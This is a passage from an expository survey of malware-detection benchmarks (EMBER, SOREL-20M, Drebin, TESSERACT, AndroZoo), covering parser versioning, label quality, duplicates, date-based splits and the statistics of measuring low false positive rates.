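*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) gives three reasons why no large public benchmark of Windows programs existed. Copyright protects many harmless programs, so researchers cannot share them. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, sells access to its collection but forbids customers to share the files. Working malware is also dangerous to people who do not know how to handle it. Newer benchmarks face similar limits on sharing harmful files.

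For each file, Anderson and Roth released its checksum, the month it appeared, a label and eight groups of features. The features include the file's size, the functions it imports from other programs and how often each byte value occurs. A researcher with access to VirusTotal can use the checksum to find the original file.

Without the original files, a team cannot run the programs, modify them to evade a detector or test a model that reads raw bytes. For this reason, Bálik, Jureček and Stamp (2025) released a collection of malware files with *RawMal-TF*. They argue that a features-only dataset limits researchers to the choices made during preprocessing. Most university groups cannot afford to buy access to the files, since a VirusTotal license costs $400,000 a year according to *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023).

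A checksum also helps only while somebody still has the file. For *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) looked up EMBER2017's labeled files on VirusTotal and retrieved 399,992 of the 400,000 malicious files but only 349,994 of the 400,000 harmless ones. If the missing harmless files are mostly rare programs, for instance, a detector's false positive rate on the remaining files could differ from its rate on the full set.

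Ponte and colleagues then split the retrieved files at random instead of keeping EMBER's split by date, so their scores are not comparable with earlier ones. On the random split, MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and a model that uses EMBER's features both had an F1 of 0.99. On programs from a different collection, dated 2019 to 2022, MalConv's average F1 was 0.52 and the feature-based model's was 0.78. The change of collection may account for part of the decline, but the random split did not show any difference between the models.

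### EMBER2017: a split by date with easy labels

EMBER2017 describes 1.1 million files. The training set has 300,000 each of malicious, harmless and unlabeled files, and the test set has 100,000 each of malicious and harmless files from November and December 2017. Anderson and Roth labeled a file harmless if no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. This left out the doubtful cases, and Anderson and Roth called the dataset relatively "easy".

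The EMBER baseline was a LightGBM model, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was above 0.999, and it detected about 93 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Preparing the features took 20 hours on a 2015 laptop, and training took three more. MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors and detected 92.2 percent at the same false positive rate. Publishing the features therefore let others repeat the experiment with little computation, but the high baseline left little room to show that a new method was better.

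### How the LIEF version changes the features

Extracting most of these features requires a parser, which finds the headers, sections and lists of functions in a PE file. EMBER's first two feature versions use the open-source parser LIEF. According to Elastic, which acquired EMBER's original publisher, feature version 1 uses LIEF 0.8.3 and feature version 2 uses LIEF 0.9.0. Elastic warns that a model trained on features from one LIEF version will have "unpredictable results" on features from another.

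One possible cause is the way EMBER turns names into numbers. LIEF describes properties of a file with names such as "LARGE_ADDRESS_AWARE", and EMBER's code hashes each such name to one of ten positions in the model's input. If a later LIEF version renamed a property, the hash function would probably assign it to a different position, and the model would receive different numbers for the same file. This is a realistic concern, because LIEF's developer described the library's naming of constants as a major design issue in a release note, LIEF (2024).

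Corrections to the parser can have a similar effect. *Release 0.11.0* (Thomas, 2021) announced fixes to how LIEF reads Authenticode, the digital signature system for Windows programs. One EMBER feature records whether a file has a signature. If the old parser missed a signature and the new one finds it, that feature changes from 0 to 1. The new value is more accurate, but a model trained on the old values may have learned to rely on the parser's mistakes. A repaired flow exporter causes the same problem with network data.

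A parser update can leave the features unchanged on some operating systems but not on others. Elastic found that LIEF 0.10.1 gave consistent version 2 features on Windows and Linux, but not on a Mac. A benchmark's maintainers therefore have to check each new parser version on each operating system, or require everyone to use the old one.

Elastic's installation files accept only version 0.9.0 of LIEF. That version requires Python 3.6, which is no longer supported, and will not install on Macs with an M1 chip. Elastic therefore added instructions for running it in Docker, which packages a program together with the old software it needs. CrowdStrike notes that teaching is one of EMBER's main uses and that students were learning about installation problems instead of malware. LIEF itself kept changing, and Thomas (2026) recalls in *LIEF v1.0.0* that LIEF's developers corrected some early design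 decisions "release after release".

Inconsistent features are especially harmful when the inconsistencies coincide with the labels. Bálik and colleagues extracted features from malware in packages dated 2023 to 2025 and combined them with EMBER2018's published features of harmless files. Their description of the extraction does not name a LIEF version. If they used a version other than 0.9.0, a model could partly separate malicious from harmless files by which version parsed them. It could also use the files' age, since EMBER's features include the date in the file header. Their best models averaged about 98.5 percent accuracy when separating types of malware from harmless files, but nobody can tell from that figure how much these differences contributed.

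EMBER2024 introduced feature version 3, which uses a different parser, pefile. Because pefile is written in Python and needs no other libraries, CrowdStrike expects a pinned version to remain installable for longer. Future pefile releases could still change the features, because 88 of the new ones record warnings and errors that pefile gives while reading a file, and an update could add or remove a warning. CrowdStrike considers such changes unlikely, but that may be too optimistic, so users still need to record the pefile version.

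Version 3 also made comparison with older data harder. It represents each file with 2,568 numbers instead of 2,381, and several describe parts of the file that version 2 ignored. Nobody can calculate these from the published version 2 features, so a team that wants version 3 features for the 2017 or 2018 files has to obtain the original files.

### Harder files in EMBER2018

EMBER2018 contains a million files, including 200,000 labeled test files. Its creators chose the files by new rules to make the test harder. *EMBER Improvements* (2019), the abstract of a talk at the CAMLIS conference, adds that they removed the worst outliers and reduced the number of files with duplicate features. They also corrected the handling of some imported functions and recalculated the 2017 features with the new code, so they had to number feature versions separately from file sets. Elastic lists three downloads,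 each with its own checksum: the 2017 files with version 1 features, the 2017 files with version 2 features, and the 2018 files with version 2 features. If a paper mentions only "EMBER2017", readers can't tell which version of the features it used.

The new selection rules make it difficult to measure drift across the two years. Suppose a detector trained on 2017 files finds 93 percent of malware in the 2017 test and 80 percent in the 2018 test. The drop could come from changes in malware, the deliberately harder selection, or both. Using version 2 features for both years removes the effect of the parser but not the effect of the selection. Elastic warns users that the selection is inconsistent between the years. Comparing months within one edition is safer. Researchers have studied drift in more detail for Android malware.

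Elastic archived the original repository on April 13, 2026, making it read-only. People can still read the code and use the checksums to verify a copy of the data from any source, but Elastic can't update the installation files or warnings there without reopening the repository. Researchers still use the EMBER2018 model. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran it from a Docker image and found that it detected 42.1 percent of the malware in one newer collection and 73.4 percent in another.

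### How researchers built EMBER2024

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, worked with the creators of the earlier editions and extended the benchmark to six file types: three kinds of Windows program, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. They collected files for exactly 64 weeks, from September 24, 2023 to December 14, 2024, in five steps:

1. Each day, they identified files that VirusTotal had received for the first time, and retrieved the antivirus results within 24 hours.
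2. They retrieved the results again at least 90 days later. For every file that appeared harmless, they made sure that VirusTotal had rescanned it at least 30 days after its first submission.
3. They labeled a file harmless if no product flagged it in the latest scan, and malicious if at least five products from unrelated companies did. They discarded the rest.
4. From each week, they drew 50,500 files at random, half of them malicious, with a fixed number of each file type. They skipped near-duplicates and files over 100 megabytes.
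5. They put the first 52 weeks (2,626,000 files) in the training part and the last 12 weeks (606,000 files) in the test part.

The rescans matter because antivirus products often miss new malware at first. The later scan probably misses some too. If 0.1 percent of the 303,000 "harmless" test files were undiscovered malware, a perfect detector would correctly flag about 303 files but appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Label errors could therefore distort the low false positive rates that security teams care about.

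To find near-duplicates, Joyce and colleagues used TLSH, a kind of checksum that gives similar values for similar files. They discarded a candidate if its TLSH distance from an already chosen file was 30 or less, but compared it only with files from the same week. A program from the last training week can therefore have a near-duplicate in the first test week. This is realistic, since detectors in use encounter new variants of old malware, but it means the overall score does not measure how well a model handles unfamiliar programs. Measuring that would require a grouped split or a search for near-duplicates across all 64 weeks.

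Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product flagged at first. The files come from all 64 weeks. The training and test parts contain none of these files and no near-duplicates of them from the same week. However, a challenge file from week 10, for example, may have a near-duplicate in the training data for week 11. Training on that near-duplicate gives the model information that was not available to the antivirus products when they missed the file. A user can avoid this by keeping only the challenge files submitted in the last 12 of the 64 weeks. About 1,180 would remain if the files are spread evenly over time.

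### Scores on ordinary and initially missed malware

The baseline is again a LightGBM model. Joyce and colleagues report its AUC and the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. For random guessing, the precision-recall area is not 0.5 but roughly the share of malicious files in the test. For challenge files and for malware from new families (groups of programs with shared code), they used the harmless files from the normal test:

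| Malicious files in the test | Number malicious | Number harmless | AUC | Precision-recall area | Precision-recall area from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal test | 303,000 | 303,000 | 0.9969 | 0.9971 | 0.50 |
| 75 families absent from training | 2,709 | 303,000 | not reported | 0.8992 | 0.01 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 303,000 | 0.9542 | 0.5722 | 0.02 |

Part of the fall in precision-recall area from 0.997 to 0.57 comes from the smaller share of malicious files. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the model finds 94.48 percent of malware in the normal test. That is about 286,270 correct alarms and 3,030 false ones, so precision is 99 percent. If the test had the same harmless files but only 6,315 of its malicious ones, chosen at random, the model would give about 5,970 correct alarms and still 3,030 false ones. Precision would fall to 66 percent even though the malware is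 no harder to detect.

The AUC does not depend on the class balance, so its fall confirms that the challenge files are harder. The chance that a random malicious file scores lower than a random harmless one rises from 0.3 percent to 4.6 percent, about fifteenfold. The results on the new families support the same conclusion, because the model's precision-recall area on them is 0.90 even though they make up an even smaller share of their test than the challenge files do. Researchers could find out how much of the fall to 0.57 is due to difficulty by calculating the precision-recall area for 6,315 random files from the normal test and comparing it with 0.57.

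Joyce and colleagues argue that the AUC does not reflect the model's performance on the challenge set because the classes are so unequal. The AUC does give little weight to the low false positive rates at which a detector has to work, but the area under the precision-recall curve changes with the ratio of malicious to benign files, and no single ratio is right for every user. The two measures can also rank models differently. On Android challenge files, a model trained only on Android apps has a higher AUC than the general model (0.91 against 0.87) but a much lower precision-recall area (0.24 against 0.76). Recall at a stated false positive rate would be easier to interpret and would not depend on the ratio.

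### Conflicting figures and the released files

Joyce and colleagues give the AUC for the normal test as 0.9949 in one passage, but as 0.9969 in their results table and a later discussion. They also report 6,315 challenge files, but their counts by file type add up to 6,291. The official dataset page, FutureComputing4AI's *EMBER2024 Dataset*, and the download instructions in FutureComputing4AI's *EMBER2024* (2025) both give 6,315. That figure also fits the published total of 3,238,315, which equals 64 weeks of 50,500 files (3,232,000) plus 6,315.

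The error is therefore probably in the counts by type. The table lists 805 challenge files for each of .NET programs (a kind of Windows program) and PDF documents, so one entry may be a copying mistake. It also gives the total number of PDF files as 12,805, which CrowdStrike's version corrects to 64,805. That version still has the challenge counts that add up to 6,291.

The released files, not descriptions of them, should define the benchmark. The size of the challenge set is the number of distinct checksums in the challenge file, and a manifest with totals by file type would have exposed the mismatch before publication. The baseline AUC should be the published model's score on the published test set, reported with the software versions. Until someone publishes that score, 0.997 is the better-supported figure because it appears in both the table and the discussion.

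Authors who use EMBER2024 also have to say which revision of its files they used. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, lists the last update to the baseline models as June 10, 2025 and to the data as August 22, 2025. The maintainers have added the output of Capa, a tool that identifies what a program can do. This addition does not necessarily change the original features or labels, but the name "EMBER2024" covers the data both before and after it. The download commands in the instructions do not specify a revision either, so authors should record the revision and checksums themselves.

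Published baselines for older datasets disagree too. Joyce and colleagues give LightGBM baseline AUCs of 0.996 on EMBER2018 and 0.998 on SOREL-20M, a larger dataset from 2020. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) reports average AUCs of 0.986 and 0.981 for LightGBM models on the same two datasets. Small AUC differences between editions are therefore weak evidence of which is harder.

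### How many harmless files a test needs

Because attacks are rare, a useful detector needs a low false positive rate, and measuring a low rate requires a large number of harmless test files. If a detector has a true false positive rate *p* and a test contains *n* independent harmless files, the number of false alarms follows a binomial distribution:

- The expected number of false alarms is *np*.
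- The standard deviation, which describes the typical variation due to chance, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

For a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, *p* is 0.001. With 1,000 harmless files, the expected number of false alarms is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the standard deviation is also about 1. The detector would raise no false alarms, and so look perfect, in 37 percent of such tests (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

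At a true false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the expected number of false alarms on EMBER2024's 303,000 harmless test files is 303, with a standard deviation of √(303 × 0.999), or about 17.4. About 95 percent of tests would give between 269 and 337 false alarms, or a measured rate of 0.089 to 0.111 percent. This is precise enough to tell a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent, but not reliably from one of 0.11 percent. At a rate of 0.001 percent, the same test measures the rate much less precisely, because the expected number is only 3 and the standard deviation is 1.7.

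If a detector wrongly flags each of *n* harmless files with a small probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of false alarms divided by the expected number is about 1/√(*np*). This relative error therefore depends on the expected number of false alarms, and halving it requires four times as many harmless files. The calculation assumes that the files are independent, and near-duplicates would make the result less certain because a detector is likely to treat them alike.

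Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, used the binomial distribution to calculate how large a test set should be. They wanted a 95 percent chance that the measured false positive rate would be within 50 percent of the true rate, for example between 0.05 and 0.15 percent when the true rate is 0.1 percent. For the rates that matter in practice, which can be as low as 0.001 percent, they recommended about a million harmless files. About 10,000 malicious files were enough to measure recall, because recall is rarely close to zero. They also showed that a small test is more likely to underestimate a low false positive rate than to overestimate it. With 1,000 harmless files and a true rate of 0.1 percent, the expected number of false alarms is one, but there is a 37 percent chance of none and a 26 percent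 chance of more than one.

Nguyen and colleagues set a stricter requirement of at least 100 expected false alarms, which makes the standard deviation about 10 percent of the expected number. This table applies the calculation to the four datasets:

| Dataset | Harmless test files | Expected at 0.1% | Expected at 0.01% | Expected at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2017 | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
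| EMBER2018 | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| EMBER2024 | 303,000 | 303 | 30 | 3 |
| SOREL-20M | 2,834,441 | 2,834 | 283 | 28 |

By the stricter rule, all four can measure a rate of 0.1 percent, only SOREL-20M can measure 0.01 percent, and none can measure 0.001 percent. The EMBER2024 figures combine all six file types. Only 6,000 of the harmless test files are PDFs, so a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent on PDFs would flag about six of them.

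### SOREL-20M: more files and disarmed malware

Harang and Rudd (2020) built SOREL-20M because EMBER was too small to measure low false positive rates and its baseline was already nearly perfect. SOREL-20M contains features and labels for almost 20 million files from January 2017 to April 2019. Its recommended split by date has 12.7 million training, 2.5 million validation and 4.2 million test files. It uses EMBER's version 2 features, so anyone adding new files has the same problem with old LIEF versions.

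SOREL-20M also includes 9.9 million malware files, which Harang and Rudd "disarmed" by setting two header fields to zero so that Windows cannot run them. Harang and Rudd left out the harmless files over possible intellectual property problems, so researchers can calculate new features only for the malware. A team can therefore measure a new detector's recall but needs another source of harmless files to measure its false positive rate. The checksums are those of the original malware, so researchers cannot use them to check that a disarmed file downloaded intact.

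The larger dataset takes more disk space and memory to use. Preparing the LightGBM baseline requires about 175 gigabytes of disk space, and training it requires a similar amount of memory. Harang and Rudd partly compensate by publishing ten trained models, five of each kind with different random starting points, so other researchers can skip the training and see how much results vary by chance.

A large test set does not help if researchers choose the alarm threshold incorrectly. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies had set the threshold on the test files or had not explained their method. Setting it on the test files is a form of test snooping, and it could change the reported recall by more than 30 percent. They instead used validation files. EMBER2018 has no validation set, so they had to create one from the training data, and another team might do so differently. SOREL-20M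 has a fixed validation set, which removes this choice.

Their results also show an error that a larger sample cannot remove. They set a threshold for a combination of SOREL-20M's five LightGBM models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, but the rate on the test files was 0.149 percent. That is about 4,230 false alarms instead of the expected 2,834, a difference that chance cannot explain, since the standard deviation is about 53. The test files were newer than the validation files, so the harmless programs had probably changed between the two periods.

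### When a small hard test can replace a large one

Joyce and colleagues suggest that researchers can use the challenge set to compare detectors quickly without a large test. A simple calculation supports this for recall. If two detectors find 50 and 53 percent of the 6,315 challenge files, their counts differ by about 189. Each count has a standard deviation of about 40, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the same number of ordinary malicious files, two good detectors might find 99.0 and 99.1 percent. They would miss about 63 and 57 files, with a standard deviation of about 8 for each count, so researchers could not tell which was better. The challenge set makes detectors easier to distinguish because their results differ more on it. Its features and labels take up 126 megabytes, compared with about 8 gigabytes for the normal test set.

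A small, hard set of malware cannot measure false positives, however, because it contains no harmless files. A detector that flagged everything would find all 6,315 challenge files. A fair comparison requires setting both detectors to the same false positive rate, which takes many harmless files. The results in the table above used all 303,000 harmless files from the normal test. A few difficult harmless files would not be enough, since the false positive rate on unusual programs can differ greatly from the rate on programs people normally use.

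A harder test may also rank detectors differently. Patel and colleagues, whose work Joyce and colleagues cite, created hard splits from 184 malware families. They trained a MalConv model on each family separately and measured how much malware it found in every other family. They then used these results to choose training and test families at three levels of difficulty, with no family in both parts. Their average scores, in percent, were:

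| Model | Usual split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) with EMBER features | 99.6 | 99.1 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| Short byte sequences | 94.9 | 79.5 | 66.1 | 58.5 |
| MalConvGCT (a later version of MalConv) | 93.3 | 83.4 | 61.5 | 33.5 |
| MalConv | 91.1 | 85.9 | 63.8 | 44.7 |

The gap between XGBoost and the next-best model grows from about 5 points on the usual split to 14 on the hard one, so a test would need fewer files to detect the gap. But MalConvGCT beats MalConv on the usual split and loses to it on all three harder ones. The harder splits measure how well a model recognizes unfamiliar families, while the usual split also measures how well it recognizes familiar ones. A team that tests only on hard malware could therefore choose a detector that finds less of the malware its users most often encounter.

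## Android malware: random splits against splits by date

In every EMBER edition, including EMBER2024 with its weekly samples, the test files are newer than the training files. Many researchers who test Android malware detectors have instead split their apps at random. A published random split is just as repeatable, but phone owners need protection from apps that appear after a detector is trained. Researchers showed how much this matters by re-testing Drebin, a well-known detector from 2014, with TESSERACT, a method for testing malware detectors over time.

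### Drebin and its duplicates

*DREBIN* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) described a detector simple enough to run on a phone. It checks an app's code and settings for about 545,000 possible features, such as permission to send text messages or the address of a particular website. During training, a linear support vector machine gives each feature a weight. Drebin then adds up the weights of the features it finds in a new app and flags the app as malware if the total passes a threshold.

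The Drebin team collected 131,611 apps between August 2010 and October 2012, mostly from Google Play. They labeled an app malicious if at least two of ten antivirus products flagged it, and removed adware as a borderline case. This left 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. They trained on about two thirds of the apps, chosen at random, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten such splits. Drebin detected 94 percent of the malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

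TU Berlin's download page offers the 5,560 malicious apps, from 179 families, to researchers who state their identity and purpose. It does not mention the harmless apps or a list of the ten random splits. With both, another team could reproduce the 94 percent result, along with any leakage in the splits.

In random splits of Drebin, much of the test malware probably had the same instructions as malware in the training part. Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024), in *R+R*, cite an analysis that compared the instruction sequences of Drebin's malicious apps and found that only 50.65 percent were unique. Each of the others had the same sequence as at least one other app. If a test app has one duplicate, the chance that a random split puts that duplicate in the training part is about two thirds, and the chance is higher if there are more duplicates. Between about 33 and 49 percent of the malware in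 an average test part therefore had an exact match in training.

In the Drebin paper's experiments, the detector had difficulty detecting a malware family when the training data contained none of its apps. Adding ten of them raised the average detection rate by more than 25 percent. A random split usually puts more than ten in the training data. The smallest of the 20 largest families has 41 apps, of which about 27 would land in the training part.

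### TESSERACT's three constraints

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three constraints for a realistic test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious apps come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by looking for functions that Android added only recently. The same should hold for the training data.
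3. The share of malware in the test part is close to the share in the real world.

Earlier researchers had proposed the first constraint, and Pendlebury and colleagues added the other two. Estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6 to 18.8 percent, so they chose 10 percent. They drew 129,728 apps dated January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a growing archive of Android apps at the University of Luxembourg. They trained on the apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016.

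The table shows F1 for Drebin and for MaMaDroid, a detector that models which functions in an app call which others. The random test was ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each after training on the other nine. Malware made up 10 percent of both the training and test data throughout.

| Choice of apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
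| Test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three constraints | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A split by date alone would not have revealed the problem. With the same split by date, but with malware making up 90 percent of both the training and test sets, Drebin had an F1 of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test, since its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.9. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99, using a random split with 86 percent malware in the test set.

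Drift explains only part of MaMaDroid's fall to 0.32. The third constraint applies only to the test part, so a team may train on any mixture of harmless and malicious apps. With equal numbers of each in training, MaMaDroid's performance over the two test years rose from 0.32 to 0.53 on the measure described below.

The test was also easier than real use because it left out apps that only one to three antivirus products flagged, about 13 percent of AndroZoo. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They excluded the rest because including them could disadvantage detectors designed with a different threshold.

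### Measuring performance over time

A single F1 for two years does not show when a detector begins to fail. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore divide the test part into equal periods, usually months, and calculate a score *f* for each. Their area under time (AUT) is the area under the line that joins these scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. For *N* periods:

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × the sum, from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1, of (*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)) / 2

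Suppose a detector's F1 in four successive periods is 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.50:

- The averages of neighboring scores are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50.
- Their sum is 1.90.
- Dividing by *N* − 1 = 3 gives an AUT of about 0.63.

The plain average of the four scores is 0.65. AUT is slightly lower because the first and last periods count half as much as the others. AUT does not show whether a detector improved or declined. The same scores in reverse order, rising from 0.50 to 0.90, would also give 0.63, so a paper should report the score for each period as well.

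Each period also needs enough apps. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, which at 10 percent malware means 100 malicious apps. If a detector's true recall is 50 percent, the standard deviation of its measured recall in a month with 100 malicious apps is 5 percentage points. A drop from 55 to 45 percent between two such months could easily be due to chance.

Over the 24 test months, Drebin's AUT for F1 was 0.58 and MaMaDroid's was 0.32. A neural network that used Drebin's features reached 0.64, although it and Drebin had scored about the same on a random split of the same apps. The choice of split therefore affected the comparison between detectors as well as their scores.

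That ranking did not last either. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained once on 2014 and tested on the next four years. The neural network appears here under the name DeepDrebin:

| Test period | Drebin, AUT for F1 | DeepDrebin, AUT for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
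| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Kan and colleagues concluded that deep learning's earlier advantage did not hold consistently. On random splits of the larger dataset, the two detectors had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84.

The extended study also gives a different result for the second constraint. Taking harmless and malicious apps from different periods raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in the smaller dataset but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the larger one. Mismatched dates can therefore make a detector look better or worse, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score won't correct for them.

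A four-year test without retraining is also unlike most real use, because security companies update their detectors. When Kan and colleagues retrained every month on all the new apps, AUT over the four years rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, but this would mean labeling 201,490 apps. Labeling only the 1 percent of apps each detector was least certain about, 1,993 in all, raised AUT to 0.63 and 0.65. A benchmark with a split by date should therefore state whether a detector may learn from the test period and how many labels it may use.

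### Duplicates in a split by date

Splitting the apps by date does not remove copies, because attackers release the same malware again. Alam and colleagues examined two datasets that other researchers had split by date. They call one of them "Drebin", but its apps date from 2019 to 2021 and share only a type of feature with the original collection. The phrase "tested on Drebin" could therefore refer to either of two datasets whose apps are about a decade apart.

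They counted two apps as duplicates if all their features were identical. About half the apps in each training set were duplicates. In July 2020, the first test month of the newer Drebin dataset, only 6.3 percent of the malicious apps remained after the team removed duplicates and apps that also appeared in earlier data. The test set averages about 200 malicious apps a month, so at that rate a typical month would keep about 13.

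Whether to remove these copies depends on the purpose of the test. For a detector that trains once, Alam and colleagues removed every test app with a copy in earlier data, so that the test would measure how well the detector handles unfamiliar apps. For a detector that retrains monthly, they removed copies only within each month, because such a detector has to keep recognizing malware that returns. After removing duplicates, they found that well-tuned XGBoost, a model based on decision trees, consistently outperformed more complex neural networks.

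The definition of a duplicate matters too. In *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection*, Zhao, Li and colleagues looked for copies at four levels: the installation file, the compiled code, the sequence of instructions and the calls to Android functions. Changing one picture in an app gives its installation file a new checksum but leaves its instructions the same, so checksums alone would miss many of the copies that inflate scores.

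### Learning the app store instead of the malware

A test can satisfy all three of TESSERACT's constraints and still contain a misleading clue, such as the store each app came from. Arp and colleagues found this problem in AndroZoo during their study of ten pitfalls. About 80 percent of AndroZoo's apps came from Google Play, but an app flagged by at least ten antivirus products had a 70 percent chance of coming from a Chinese app store. A team that samples without controlling for store will probably get its harmless apps from Google Play and its malware from other stores.

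To measure the effect, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. The first added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, and the second added 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They then trained a linear model on each dataset, once with Drebin's features and once with features based on sequences of instructions:

| Features | Measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
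|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| Drebin | Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 |
| Instruction sequences | Accuracy | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Instruction sequences | Recall | 0.883 | 0.734 |

With Drebin's features, the share of malware the model missed rose from 3.6 to 15.4 percent, while accuracy hardly changed because most of the apps were harmless. The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the model had partly learned to recognize Google's app store.

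The experiment does not show how much of the drop came from losing this clue, because malware on Google Play has passed Google's checks and may be harder to detect anyway. Removing store-related features while keeping the same apps would separate the two effects. Either way, results on the first dataset overstate how well the model would find malware among apps from a single store.

### Why a growing archive needs a frozen list

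Unlike EMBER, AndroZoo gives researchers access to the apps themselves, and it encourages them to make their experiments reproducible. But the archive keeps growing, from just over 8.5 million apps when Pendlebury and colleagues described it to 27,429,858 now. They estimated that extracting features from the whole archive could take up to three years on their servers, so each team works with a sample. Two teams that follow the same sampling rule, such as "1,000 apps from each month of 2016", will almost certainly draw different apps.

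Labels can change too, because antivirus products revise their verdicts. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because earlier research had found that verdicts settle after about a year. The share of malicious apps in the archive was 18.8 percent in their study and 16.3 percent in 2023, according to Kan and colleagues. New apps and revised verdicts could both have contributed to the drop.

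Each study therefore needs a manifest with a frozen list of checksums, so that others can retrieve exactly the same apps. *Dada*, a collection of Android datasets adjusted to reduce bias, for example, contains checksums and some characteristics of each app, and users download the apps from AndroZoo or VirusShare, another malware archive. A study's manifest should also give the date of the antivirus results behind each label.

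A split by date also depends on which date the team uses. Pendlebury and colleagues used the dex_date field, as AndroZoo's maintainers recommended. For about 25,000 apps, they compared it with the date VirusTotal first saw the app, and the two always matched. They still advise researchers to discard impossible dates, such as those in the future.

Information about an app can be newer than the app itself. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (*AndroZoo*, 2024) added descriptions, ratings and other Google Play data to the AndroZoo archive. According to AndroZoo's *Google Play Metadata* page, the download count listed for a 2020 version of an app may be from 2023. A detector that used this count would have information from three years after that version's release, even if the split by date were otherwise correct. The archive records when it acquired the data, so researchers can exclude such cases.

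### One split by date is one draw from history

TESSERACT covers only one sequence of years, 2014 followed by 2015 and 2016, and a new malware family or a change to Android might have made those years unusually hard. With random splits, a team can draw ten and see how much the score varies. Random splits are also useful for estimating how a detector would perform without drift, provided that the second and third constraints hold. Splitting by date is unsuitable for one kind of privacy test because the split itself reveals the answer.

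Researchers can answer the objection by testing on several successive periods. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, did this with six detectors, including Drebin and MaMaDroid. They collected 115,558 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2011 to 2023, and used only apps from Google Play to avoid the store clue. They trained on two years, tested on the next two, then moved the window forward by a year, which gave ten splits. Another eight splits used malware from VirusShare.

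On the AndroZoo data, F1 ranged from 0.651 to 0.935 depending on the period. Each detector beat the others on some measure in at least one split, so a team that tested on a single split could have chosen a period that favored its own detector, even by accident. The detectors' scores tended to rise and fall together, which suggests the period mattered more than the features. Changing the test from half malware to 10 percent malware lowered F1 by an average of 19.7 percent.

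Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive detector that used only an app's package name, such as "com.example.game". It performed about as well as the six serious detectors and sometimes better. Package names carry little information about what an app does, so even a careful split by date can leave accidental clues in the data.

Neighboring AndroZoo splits share a test year, so the ten splits do not give ten independent results. Only five have test periods that do not overlap. Five is much better than one, but too few to estimate precisely how a detector will do in the next two years. The most recent years are also the hardest to include, because when Tegegn and Rubin collected their data in 2025, AndroZoo had fewer than 100 distinct malicious apps for each year from 2024 onwards.

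Results also vary by chance within a single period. Alam and colleagues trained a published neural network five times with the same data and settings, changing only its random starting point. Its average monthly F1 was 0.793 in the best run and 0.687 in the worst. A team that trains once per period could mistake a difference of this size for drift, so it should train several times in each period.

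Newer datasets cover enough years for such tests. *LAMDA* (2025) has over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and includes 1,380 malware families. About 37 percent of its apps are malicious, so users have to reduce that share in the test set to meet TESSERACT's third constraint.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset with published splits and code. The dataset has three descriptions of each app, based on its static features, the functions it calls and its behavior. Models that used different descriptions agreed less often as time passed. A small edition, *McNdroid tiny for NeurIPS* (2026), has a version number and a checksum for each file.

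## Software vulnerabilities: duplicates, labels and PrimeVul

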